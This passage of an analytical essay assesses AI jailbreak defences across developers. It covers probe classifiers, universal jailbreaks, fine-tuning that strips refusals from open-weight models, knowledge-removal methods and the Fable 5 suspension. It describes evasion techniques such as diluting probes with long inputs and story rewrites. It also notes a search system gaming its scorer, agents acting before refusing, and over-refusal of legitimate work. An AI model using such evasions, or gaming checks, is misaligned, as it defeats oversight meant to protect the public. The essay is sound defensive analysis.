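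The training set had only 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 ordinary harmless requests and 41 conversations that gradually become malicious. Security specialists selected and labelled the short attacks. A developer with access to such specialists could make a similar set.

Long inputs caused the most trouble for the probes. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, enough for several complete software projects, and an attacker can hide a harmful request in an input that long. The simplest probe gives every token a score and takes the average. Suppose a 900,000-token input contains 100 harmful tokens that score 8, and the rest score −2. The average is about −1.999, so the harmful request makes almost no difference. An attention probe gives more weight to the tokens that seem relevant, but even if each harmful token had 100 times the weight of an ordinary one, all 100 would make up only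 about 1% of the total weight.

Taking the highest score instead of the average avoids this dilution, but a single unusually high score can cause a false alarm. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of such a score, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would trigger the probe about 59% of the time.

Google's chosen design is a compromise. It takes a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens, and then uses the highest of those averages. For the run that ends at token t, the average is

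v̄_t = (α_(t−9)v_(t−9) + … + α_t v_t) / (α_(t−9) + … + α_t)

where v is a token's score and α its weight. A short harmful passage can still stand out, while a single freak token has less influence.

The table compares this design with some alternatives. Anthropic researchers published the running-average method in 2025. For the last column, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each attack as part of a story.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Known jailbreaks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed |
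|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Running average, then highest value | 1.7% | 13.6% | 3.0% | 14.2% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 3.3% | 35.5% |
| Google's chosen probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructed to classify | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

Google's chosen probe was trained only on short prompts, but it handled long prompts almost as well as the attention probe trained on them. Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

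The team also combined the probe with a language model. The probe allows requests with very low scores, blocks those with very high scores, and passes the rest to Gemini. When Gemini 2.5 Flash judged about 8% of requests, the combination made fewer errors than either part alone. One setting made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The uncertainty in these comparisons is large, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

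The results were much weaker against people trying to evade detection. The chosen probe missed 42.5% of the attacks that Gemini rewrote as stories and 26% of the conversations that became malicious over several turns. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks. Even the story test was fairly easy, since Gemini rewrote each attack only once, without revising it in response to the probe.

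Google's experience with Anthropic's method also shows how much can go wrong when a developer adopts a published defence. The running average caught nearly all the long attacks on Gemini, but it flagged 75% of the harmless conversations about security. The cause may be Google's implementation rather than the method. On public data sets, Google's simple linear probes had a median score of 0.81, against 0.94 for other researchers' version, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Kramár and colleagues think this is because they had tuned their training settings for larger probes. If a leading laboratory can get a poor result from a basic published technique, a smaller company could easily do the same and not notice.

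Automation may make the rebuilding easier. Google used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, to try about 2,500 probe designs. The best was about as accurate as the one the researchers had designed by hand. But the researchers first had to put a lot of work into the scoring. In a related search for jailbreaks, AlphaEvolve produced prompts so long that they crashed the servers, and these scored well because the software counted a missing reply as a success.

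### Why Gemini was still weak in July

Kramár and colleagues say their findings led to the deployment of cyber probes in public versions of Gemini. But about six months later, FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks of Gemini 3.1 Pro in every domain except biology.

For chemical, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats, the explanation may be that Google built these probes for something else. There is no reason to expect a probe that detects requests for malware to react to a question about explosives. Google would need new examples for each subject, and specialists to label them.

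The weakness in cyber is more surprising. In Google's own tests, the probe it chose caught 91% of short, undisguised attacks, but when FAR.AI sent Gemini 3.1 Pro plain cyber requests, Google's system blocked none of them before the model answered. That is hard to explain if the same kind of probe was running and could block requests. Google may have put the probes on other Gemini products, used them to flag accounts for review, or set the threshold very high to avoid annoying programmers, but the public record doesn't show which.

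Gemini's results show that a company can understand a defence well enough to publish improvements to it, deploy it, and still sell a model that is easy to jailbreak. They don't show that probes are useless or that Google failed to copy Anthropic properly. Google's probe missed many rewritten attacks in the company's own tests, so it might not have stopped the jailbreaks even if it had blocked every plain request.

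### Why companies protected biology first

Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had many universal jailbreaks in chemistry but none in biology. SpaceXAI and Google evidently know how to make a model resist this sort of attack in at least one subject, so a general lack of know-how doesn't explain the weakness in chemistry. They may have just put other things first.

Gleave's first explanation is that every developer began with biological threats. Their early voluntary commitments focused on these, so they have had more time to improve those safeguards. He suspects that some companies never made chemical, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats a top priority. Extending the protection to these threats requires a new data set, checks that the model doesn't refuse too much, and perhaps some chemists to review difficult cases. This work doesn't depend on any new discovery, but Gleave points out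 that many safeguards teams are small.

His other explanation is that the boundary between harmless and harmful requests is clearer in biology than in chemistry. SecureBio has published a scheme called BioTIER that sorts biological questions into those a model may answer for anyone, those it should answer only for trusted users, and those it should never answer. Growing bacteria in a dish is taught in schools, for example, while turning a pathogen into a weapon has no obvious legitimate use. In chemistry, international treaties already name the most dangerous substances, so the sensitive knowledge is mostly about manufacturing, and much of that also has ordinary industrial uses.

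However, as Gleave himself argues, the unclear boundary doesn't excuse the results. Half of FAR.AI's requests openly stated a harmful purpose, and a developer can refuse someone who says they plan to kill people without settling how to handle dual-use questions. A universal jailbreak had to work on three-quarters of all the requests in a domain, so even if it got an answer to every technical question, it also had to succeed on at least half of the openly malicious requests.

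Low priority therefore explains the weakness in chemistry and explosives better than a lack of know-how does. Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, also doubted that companies earn much from the chemistry questions a stricter filter would block. By contrast, Gleave says that all the developers are now working hard on cyber, partly because of attention from the US government, but that testers still find serious jailbreaks. More effort would probably help, but harmful cyber requests are harder to separate from ordinary work, so the example of biology doesn't show that more effort would be enough.

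The biology results are also the best evidence for Premise 3, because four companies' different models all withstood the same attacks. But they don't show that one company's defence passed to another. SpaceXAI may have adapted published methods or developed its own when it strengthened Grok 4.5. The four systems may also differ in ways that FAR.AI's static test couldn't detect.

The gap between the two subjects may have narrowed at Google since then. In Gray Swan's tests of the newer Gemini 4 Neon, attacks succeeded about as often in biology (6.2%) as in chemistry (5.7%). Because these tests differ from FAR.AI's, the results don't show whether chemistry has become safer or biology less safe.

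### Classifiers that anyone can download

A developer with few safety staff could start with a ready-made classifier. Meta has offered one since 2023. Llama Guard is a language model that labels requests and answers as safe or unsafe, using a list of harms that in later versions includes weapons of mass destruction. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons about whether a text breaks a policy the developer writes. The developer can change the policy without retraining the model.

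These classifiers save a company much of the initial work. But OpenAI warned that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, and that the model's reasoning takes time and computing power. A company using these classifiers also has to write a policy that distinguishes, say, a chemistry student from a poisoner, and writing it takes much of the expertise.

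A company without training data can probably get a useful filter by giving a language model instructions, but it may have to pay for a fairly strong model. In Google's tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had instructions but no special training for the task, had a slightly lower overall error rate than the chosen probe. Eight alternative sets of instructions made no significant improvement. However, Flash wrongly flagged 14% of harmless security questions, compared with 7% for the probe. Flash-Lite, a smaller and cheaper version, missed 55% of the attacks in long prompts. In Anthropic's 2025 experiments, trained classifiers outperformed a larger model that worked from instructions.

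Attackers can download a public classifier too and test thousands of disguises for harmful requests on their own computers, where no provider will notice or ban them. They can then send only the promising ones to the real service. If many companies use the same classifier unchanged, a disguise that defeats it may work on all of them. A public classifier is much better than none, but a company that relies on one needs other safeguards whose details attackers can't study.

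### Agreeing on which jailbreaks are serious

Developers can't share fixes efficiently while they disagree about which flaws need fixing. Gleave says that FAR.AI reported what it considered a severe universal jailbreak to one developer, which replied that fixing it was not on its roadmap, while another developer treated a similar finding as an emergency. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that developers dispute how severe a finding is, set their own deadlines for fixing it, and don't guarantee that they will act.

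Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks in 2026, which it had worked on with partner organisations. The levels run from 0, for findings that are merely informative, to 4, for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on four scores:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. If it adds nothing, the finding gets level 0 whatever the other scores are.
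- Breadth is how many kinds of target or task it works on. A technique that works on only one software flaw scores zero.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little work and skill it takes to turn the technique into a real attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. One that is already public gets the full score, and one that took a specialist months to find and remains secret gets zero.

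The sum of the scores gives a provisional level. Reviewers may raise it, for example if the developer has no quick way to fix the problem, but they may not lower it.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. When the flaw became public in December 2021, a jailbreak that let a model find it would have been serious, because no other tool could. The same jailbreak today would rate level 0, since every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

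If a jailbreak's severity is measured against existing tools, including rival models, a jailbreak of Claude scores lower when a competitor's model already gives the same help, because it adds little to what an attacker can do. The lower score fairly reflects the extra harm, but if every company used the scale this way, each could cite the others' weak safeguards as a reason not to hurry with its own repairs.

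The Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system for jailbreaks in November. It is based on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, so it closely resembles Anthropic's. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first. A common scale would make it harder for one company to dismiss a finding that another treats as urgent, but it would not by itself make either company fix the problem by a particular date.

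Gleave would like similar standards for subjects other than cybersecurity. He suggests that developers begin by publishing the rules they already use. Outsiders could then see where the companies agree, and could argue about the rest.

### What holds companies back

Computing costs are a smaller obstacle than they used to be. Kramár and colleagues note that checking every exchange with a model as capable as the one it protects could double the cost of the service, but a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model. Specialists' time and lost customers probably cost more than computing.

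Most requests are harmless, so even a low rate of false alarms can affect many customers. Google's chosen probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding requests in its tests. If 100 of every million requests were attacks, the probe would catch about 91 of them and flag about 7,000 harmless requests, at the rates Google measured. That is why Google weighted the false-alarm rate ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks when it set its thresholds. Sending uncertain cases to a language model reduces the problem. A company that sells coding tools also risks losing customers to a competitor that interrupts them less.

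Secrecy makes cooperation difficult even when developers would have very little to reveal. At a FAR.AI workshop, someone proposed that developers tell each other before they train a model to reason in a form that people can't read, without having to explain how they would do it. According to The Cognitive Revolution, the proposal met real resistance because companies feared leaking intellectual property. Data on refusals should be less commercially sensitive, but Gleave says no company has much incentive to be the first to share it. He would like the Frontier Model Forum to organise the exchange.

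Some of the data would be dangerous to publish. An attacker could learn which experiments experts fear most from a list of biology questions that a model must never answer. Gleave would therefore have developers share such lists privately, with security precautions, though export rules may complicate this when the companies are in different countries. He is more comfortable publishing much of the cyber data, because people already know broadly what counts as attack and defence. Researchers would also benefit from public collections of harmless requests that models should answer, since many researchers lack good data for measuring over-refusal.

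Companies may also worry that cooperation will lead to antitrust claims. In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development was an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Exchanging examples of attacks would probably be much easier to defend in court than agreeing to slow down. An agreement on which requests every model must refuse might be harder to defend, because it limits what customers can buy. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's questions for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but favoured guidance from regulators.

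### What pushes them to adopt safeguards

Some of the pressure comes from the companies' own promises. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes the frameworks in which developers set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and promise extra safeguards once a model crosses them. Each company writes its own framework, so two models with similar abilities may not get similar protection.

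Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The body could give them a place to agree on tests and share data. It would do less for the models with the weakest defences if companies such as SpaceXAI stayed outside.

Governments can reach more of the industry. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). In the United States, six companies, including Google and SpaceX, have voluntarily agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December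 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). The effect of these commitments on jailbreaks will depend on whether the auditors try to break the safeguards or only check that the company has a procedure for doing so.

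## Where the same defences do not carry over

Even if regulators push a company to adopt a defence, it still has to work on that company's product. Premise 3 is weakest for open-weight models, where whoever runs the model decides which safeguards to keep, and for subjects such as computer security, where harmful and legitimate requests often look the same.

### What retraining does to a downloaded model

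The main safeguard left in a downloaded model is its training to refuse. Fine-tuning, or further training on a fairly small set of examples, can remove that too.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) measured how easily tampering can remove safeguards from open-weight models. The group, which includes several FAR.AI researchers, tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They tested 40 settings for each model and attack, and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge by no more than a tenth. This limit excludes attacks that damage a model so badly that it is little use to an attacker, even if it never refuses. Without the limit, one attack cut Qwen3-8B's score from 59% to 18%.

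An automatic judge rated how fully and convincingly the altered models answered harmful requests, on a scale from 0 to 1. All 21 models scored above 0.74 under the attack that worked best on each. Larger models did no better in a preliminary test, in which fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 64 harmful examples raised its score to 0.93. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened refusals, so a business that adapts a model to its own work may damage the safeguards by accident.

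Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make refusals survive retraining. Hossain and colleagues applied seven of them to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while leaving the model useful. One method, TAR, simulates attacks during training so the model learns to resist them. A version that TAR's inventors released had a worst score 0.12 lower than the original model's, but it got only about 18% on the knowledge test, compared with 45% for the original.

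Some defences worked against a much weaker attack, a short training run in which only 2% of the examples were harmful. In that test, the Booster method cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defences might help a company that lets customers fine-tune models on its servers, where it can limit the training. Against the full-strength attack, the scores stayed at 0.82 or higher.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

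A model that has learned to refuse still has the dangerous knowledge, so a developer might do better to keep the model from acquiring it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on all the data and some without documents related to biological threats. They flagged suspicious documents with a list of keywords. The strictest version left out every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. Another version used a small classifier to recheck flagged documents in the last phase of training, and restored nearly half of them. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

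Researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of dangerous subjects.

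Filtering fails when the attacker supplies the information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and gave the models the abstract that contained each answer. The filtered models did well, because they could still read and reason. The researchers point out that someone who can find the right paper gains little from having a model repeat its contents. That is reasonable for a single fact, but less so for a strong model that can combine and explain a hundred papers. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstracts, which is a good reason to combine it with filtering. But no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

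The retraining attacks also used modest computing power. One took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and a determined group could easily use more. The models were weak too, since the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered version scored 50% on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of biosecurity knowledge on which guessing would score 25%. A more capable model might infer more of the missing material.

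Data filters miss some hazardous documents and remove some harmless ones. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, note that when the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* is set to catch 98% of the hazardous documents, only 44% of what it removes is hazardous. A looser setting would keep more harmless biology text but let more hazardous text through.

### Confining knowledge to parts the developer can delete

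Shilov and colleagues try to reduce the harm from labelling mistakes by reserving some of the model's parameters for the dangerous subject. Training on text labelled dangerous changes only those parameters. During training on text labelled safe, the software switches them off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. Unlabelled text can change any parameter, but unlabelled dangerous text mostly changes the reserved ones, because they already handle the subject. Before release, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

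The researchers tested this on a model with 254 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia, with biology standing in for dangerous knowledge. After the deletion, the model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to get back to the level of an ordinary model. A model treated with RMU, a standard method for making a finished model unlearn something, needed only 13 million. Filtering did about as well as deletion, with the model needing 85 or 92 million tokens depending on how strict the filter was. Deletion's main advantage over filtering was a better balance between what the model lost and what it kept, but training on general knowledge was 6% slower.

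Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extend the idea to several subjects at once. In their method, GRAM, each layer of the model contains a large main block and a few small modules, and the output is

h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

Here h_in is the input, E₁ is the main block, and each other E is a module for one subject, such as virology or cybersecurity. Each module's switch m is 1 when the module is on and 0 when off. Four modules therefore give 16 possible versions of the model from a single training run. A developer could serve the full version to vetted customers and delete the modules from the copy it publishes.

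The researchers measured the remaining knowledge by how far through training an ordinary model would have reached the same level, so a score of 1 means that nothing is missing. With accurate labels, GRAM removed knowledge about as well as filtering did. When only half of the data had labels, the subjects to be removed scored 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering, because the filter let all the unlabelled text through.

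Models with up to 5 billion parameters showed the same pattern, and the removal was more thorough in the larger ones. But the attackers had only about half a million tokens for retraining, a tiny fraction of what O'Brien and colleagues allowed. Roland and colleagues don't know whether the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot would weaken the separation, and they accept that a clean separation may be impossible where dangerous and useful skills overlap.

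Both methods require a developer to train a new model, but REX, the method in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026), starts from a finished one. It applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. REX adds eight new experts to every layer, copied from those that handle dangerous text more often than general text. Further training moves the dangerous knowledge into the new experts and lets it fade from the old ones. The developer then deletes the new experts and uses RMU to remove the dangerous knowledge that remains.

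The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the WMDP biology test. "Further training" means training on 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data, from which the researchers had removed life-science material.

| | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| New experts deleted | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| New experts deleted, then cleanup (the REX model) | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
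| REX model after further training, with the experts put back during training and deleted again | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |
| REX model after further training without the experts | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| RMU alone, after the same further training | 78.3 | 82.0 | 60.8 |

Jin and colleagues emphasise the result in which Qwen3.5 rises only to 42.8%. That result is useful to the developer, which can train the complete model and delete the experts just before release. People who download the public version don't have those experts, so the row without them is a better guide to what happens when they train it further. In that row, Qwen3.5 returns to 63.0%, almost exactly its score before the cleanup, although the training data contained no life sciences. The cleanup had evidently suppressed much of the knowledge without removing it.

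REX still did better than RMU alone on all three models, though by only about five points on Gemma 4. On the equivalent cybersecurity test, the REX models scored about 36% after training without the experts, so the removal lasted better there. The main experiments don't include an attacker who retrains the model on dangerous material, which would presumably restore more of what was removed.

Of these replacements, filtering has the best evidence, because O'Brien and colleagues tested it against the hardest attacks. But that evidence concerns factual knowledge in small models. Nobody has shown that a developer can publish the parameters of a model as capable as Fable 5 and keep it from helping with weapons.

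### The same model on a host's servers

Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can add its own safeguards. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) tested a defence that needs no training. It marks off the user's message, tells the model to treat it as data, and adds a reminder of the safety rules. The model then rereads its answer separately from the conversation and judges whether the text is harmful.

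The researchers sent 300 harmful requests, first as one fixed prompt each and then using another language model that could revise its attack up to ten times. They also sent 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts succeed, no added defence | 34.0% | 21.7% |
| Fixed prompts succeed, layered defence | 9.7% | 4.0% |
| Adaptive attack succeeds, no added defence | 74.3% | 47.7% |
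| Adaptive attack succeeds, layered defence | 45.0% | 11.7% |
| Harmless requests refused, no added defence | 9.6% | 8.0% |
| Harmless requests refused, layered defence | 19.6% | 25.6% |

The layers clearly helped, but far less than tests with fixed prompts suggested. On Qwen, most of the improvement over a single input defence came from checking the answer, which depends on how well the model recognises harm in its own writing. That dependence probably explains part of the difference between the two models. An earlier design applied its defences only to requests that a classifier flagged as risky. The classifier marked 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe, and those requests accounted for 73% of the successful attacks.

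Most of the adaptive attacker's advantage came from having more tries. In a smaller test on 100 requests, an attacker that never saw Qwen's answers got past the layered defence on 41, compared with 48 for one that did. A host could therefore improve its protection a good deal by limiting attempts and closing suspicious accounts, though Bayoumi and colleagues did not test this.

All these figures are for attackers who can only send prompts to somebody else's server. A person who downloads Qwen can leave out both layers and then retrain the model, so the 45.0% doesn't apply to them. A careful host can protect its own service by adopting much of what Anthropic and OpenAI do, but an attacker can go to a less careful host or run the model on a rented computer.

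### When the same request can be harmful or legitimate

Controlling the servers doesn't solve every problem. Suppose that 1,000 people ask a model to find the security flaws in a program, and one of them intends to attack it. If they all send the same words, a classifier that reads only the text has to treat them all alike. It can refuse 999 legitimate users to stop one attacker, or it can help everybody. In general, if a share q of the people who send a particular request mean harm, the number of legitimate users refused for each harmful one is

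(1 − q)/q

Better training can help a classifier tell different requests apart, but when the requests are identical, the developer can reduce this number only by knowing more about the user. Anthropic makes the same point about penetration testing, in which a company pays specialists to break into its own systems. The specialists do what criminals do, and the difference lies in who is doing the work and whether they have permission. Until Anthropic can check both, it intends Fable 5 to block such work for everyone.

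The boundary also depends on other companies' models. Anthropic treats finding a software flaw as high-risk if other widely available models couldn't easily find it, and as low-risk if they could. The same request can therefore go from high-risk to low-risk when a competitor releases a better model. A developer that copied Anthropic's classifier would have to keep updating this boundary, and one with a weaker model could use Anthropic's definition to justify blocking very little.

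Biology has the same problem. To make the blood-pressure drug captopril, scientists isolated the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash. When Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier in August, the change mainly helped students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research. A question about a blood test is fairly easy to distinguish from one about a weapon, but a virologist's question may not be. For professional researchers, Anthropic plans to rely on checking who they are, which a developer can't do once anyone can download its model.

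### How a narrow jailbreak took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. In the month before, it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's cyber safeguards. Its staff, the American and British governments and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from looking for. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the jailbreak described to the company was essentially to ask the model to read a particular program and fix any flaws, which is a request programmers make every day.

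On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to immediately stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls.

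Anthropic obeyed but objected the same day. It argued that a narrow potential jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The flaws found in the demonstration it had seen were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

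Further tests supported this. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also reproduce the exploit, including Haiku 4.5, one of its weakest. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so outsiders can't tell whether officials had other evidence or feared that the same trick would expose worse flaws in other software.

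On 26 June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, reportedly because of similar worries about cyberattacks, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. That day the government also let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

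Fable 5 returned with the new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique over 99% of the time but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic hasn't said how much more often, so nobody outside the company can work out how much the extra protection disrupts programmers' work.

Anthropic sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could also find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, so the new classifier mostly changed which model would find them. The classifier may help more when someone uses the same wording on harder targets, where Fable 5's greater ability would matter.

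FAR.AI's later comparison, in July, counted only universal jailbreaks, so it could not have detected a problem like the one Amazon reported. A government worried about narrow jailbreaks would need a different test.

### An attacker can choose the weakest capable model

The tests of older models after Amazon's report show why one company's safeguards may make little difference to an attacker. If several models can do a task, the attacker will pick the one that is easiest to misuse:

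attacker's cost = the lowest cost of misusing any model that is good enough for the task

FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons costs about $102 for Grok 4.5 and over $14,200 for Fable 5. If Grok can provide what the attacker wants, the jailbreak still costs about $102 even if Anthropic makes Fable 5 ten times harder to jailbreak. If an open-weight model can provide it, the attacker may be able to get a version with no safeguards for the cost of retraining, or for free if somebody has already shared an altered copy.

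But an attacker needs a model that is good enough for the task. The study of jailbroken Claude models found that a strong model can give better answers after a jailbreak than a weaker one gives without one. For the most demanding work, an attacker may therefore have to jailbreak one of the best models. Protecting those models gives defenders time until less protected models catch up. A 2024 report cited by Hossain and colleagues found that open models trailed closed ones by 5 to 22 months on benchmarks. That is long enough to fix a lot of vulnerable software, but probably not to prepare for a new biological threat.

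Poorly protected models can also lower the standard for better protected ones, as they can under the draft severity scales for jailbreaks. Anthropic defended Fable 5 partly by arguing that its safeguards reduced the risks to roughly those of models already in use across the industry. If every company used that test, the least protected of the capable models would set the acceptable level of risk for all of them.

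FAR.AI's claim that the leaders offer every other developer a proven path to the same protection is therefore wrong for open-weight models, at least for now. A developer could keep its parameters private, but then it would no longer be offering an open-weight model. For dual-use work on hosted models, the path exists but has a bigger drawback, because the wide margins that protect Fable 5 also block harmless requests from programmers, who are among the industry's best customers. If Google and SpaceXAI matched Fable 5's protection on every subject, attackers would lose two easy targets, but the gain in safety would depend on what the best open-weight model could do.

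## What evidence would support a claim about the whole field

FAR.AI tested one flagship model from each of four companies, using fixed attacks in plain chat and requests about weapons and hacking. A claim about the whole industry depends on Premise 4, that the tested models resemble the rest of the field in the respects that matter. That premise is true only if the results carry over to other developers, harms, attackers and settings (such as agents, long conversations and other languages), and to later versions.

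### Where results fail to carry over

DeepSeek was not one of the four companies. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI reports that low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of DeepSeek's V4-Pro model in 98% to 100% of tests in every domain. A public jailbreak for the company's previous model still worked unchanged, so DeepSeek had released V4-Pro without fixing a known flaw. An earlier comparison of ten commercial models, *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models*, found attack success rates from 2% for Claude Opus 4 to 96% for a small Mistral model.

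Protection can also be uneven within one subject. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) sent 398 hazardous biology questions to 52 models from ten developers, without using a jailbreak. Most models answered every question on one theme, which the researchers keep secret for safety. For each of the four most cautious models, that theme accounted for more than 40% of the hazardous questions the model answered.

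Tests with weak attackers reveal little about how well models resist strong ones. Shen (2026), writing in *China Science Daily*, describes a test of 38 models on 313 high-risk questions about science and technology. Direct requests succeeded 7.6% of the time, but requests that combined an invented scenario with leading examples succeeded 53.8% of the time.

Even an ordinary change to the system prompt can greatly affect how often a jailbreak succeeds. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the model and the attack the same and varied the system prompt using personality descriptions unrelated to safety. One attack on Llama 2 succeeded 2% of the time with the default prompt and 58% of the time when the prompt described a conscientious character. The success rate of another attack, on Llama 3.1, fell from 54% to 2% under one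 of the personalities.

Park and colleagues emphasise that at least one personality made the attack more successful in 18 of 21 combinations of model and attack. But they compared five personalities with one default, so even if personality had no effect, at least one would beat the default by chance about five times in six, or in 17 or 18 of the 21 combinations. The size of the largest shifts is better evidence of an effect. All seven models were small and older, and none had external filters, which might have caught some of the harmful answers regardless of the system prompt.

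Agents add further variation, because the software that gives a model its tools also affects what it does. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* tested 16 combinations of model and agent software. These combinations refused between 7% and 74% of legitimate research tasks, and between 1% and 62% of tasks that concealed a hazard.

On 3 December 2026, Arena, a company that ranks AI models, published a test of 15 open-weight models acting as agents. It took 735 harmful requests from real conversations and ran each one five times in a sealed environment. According to Ifeng Tech, the models complied in about 15% of runs on average, ranging from 3.6% for Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax's M3.1 Flash. Models that began by using a tool complied 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for those that began by writing a reply. In 29.5% of cases, the model refused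 only after taking an action. A test that scored only the final message would have counted those cases as refusals.

### What two out of four can tell us

Two of the four developers FAR.AI tested resisted its attacks. If FAR.AI had drawn those four at random from a large field, the standard 95% interval for the share of all developers that would resist would run from about 7% to 93%. If the true share were 7%, a random draw of four would include two or more resistant developers only about one time in 40. The upper limit follows from the same reasoning with "resistant" and "vulnerable" swapped.

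Even if all four had resisted, the interval's lower limit would have been 40%. To raise it above 90%, FAR.AI would have needed 36 randomly chosen developers with no failures. It picked well-known models from large companies rather than choosing at random, and those companies probably have more money and staff for safeguards than most.

However, only a few companies make leading models, so testers could include all of them. If there are ten, FAR.AI's result means that between two and eight have models that would resist its attacks. Testing the six that FAR.AI didn't test would show exactly how many do.

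Adding more models from the same developers helps less than the number of models suggests, because they often share training methods and filters. A standard formula for the effective sample size is

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

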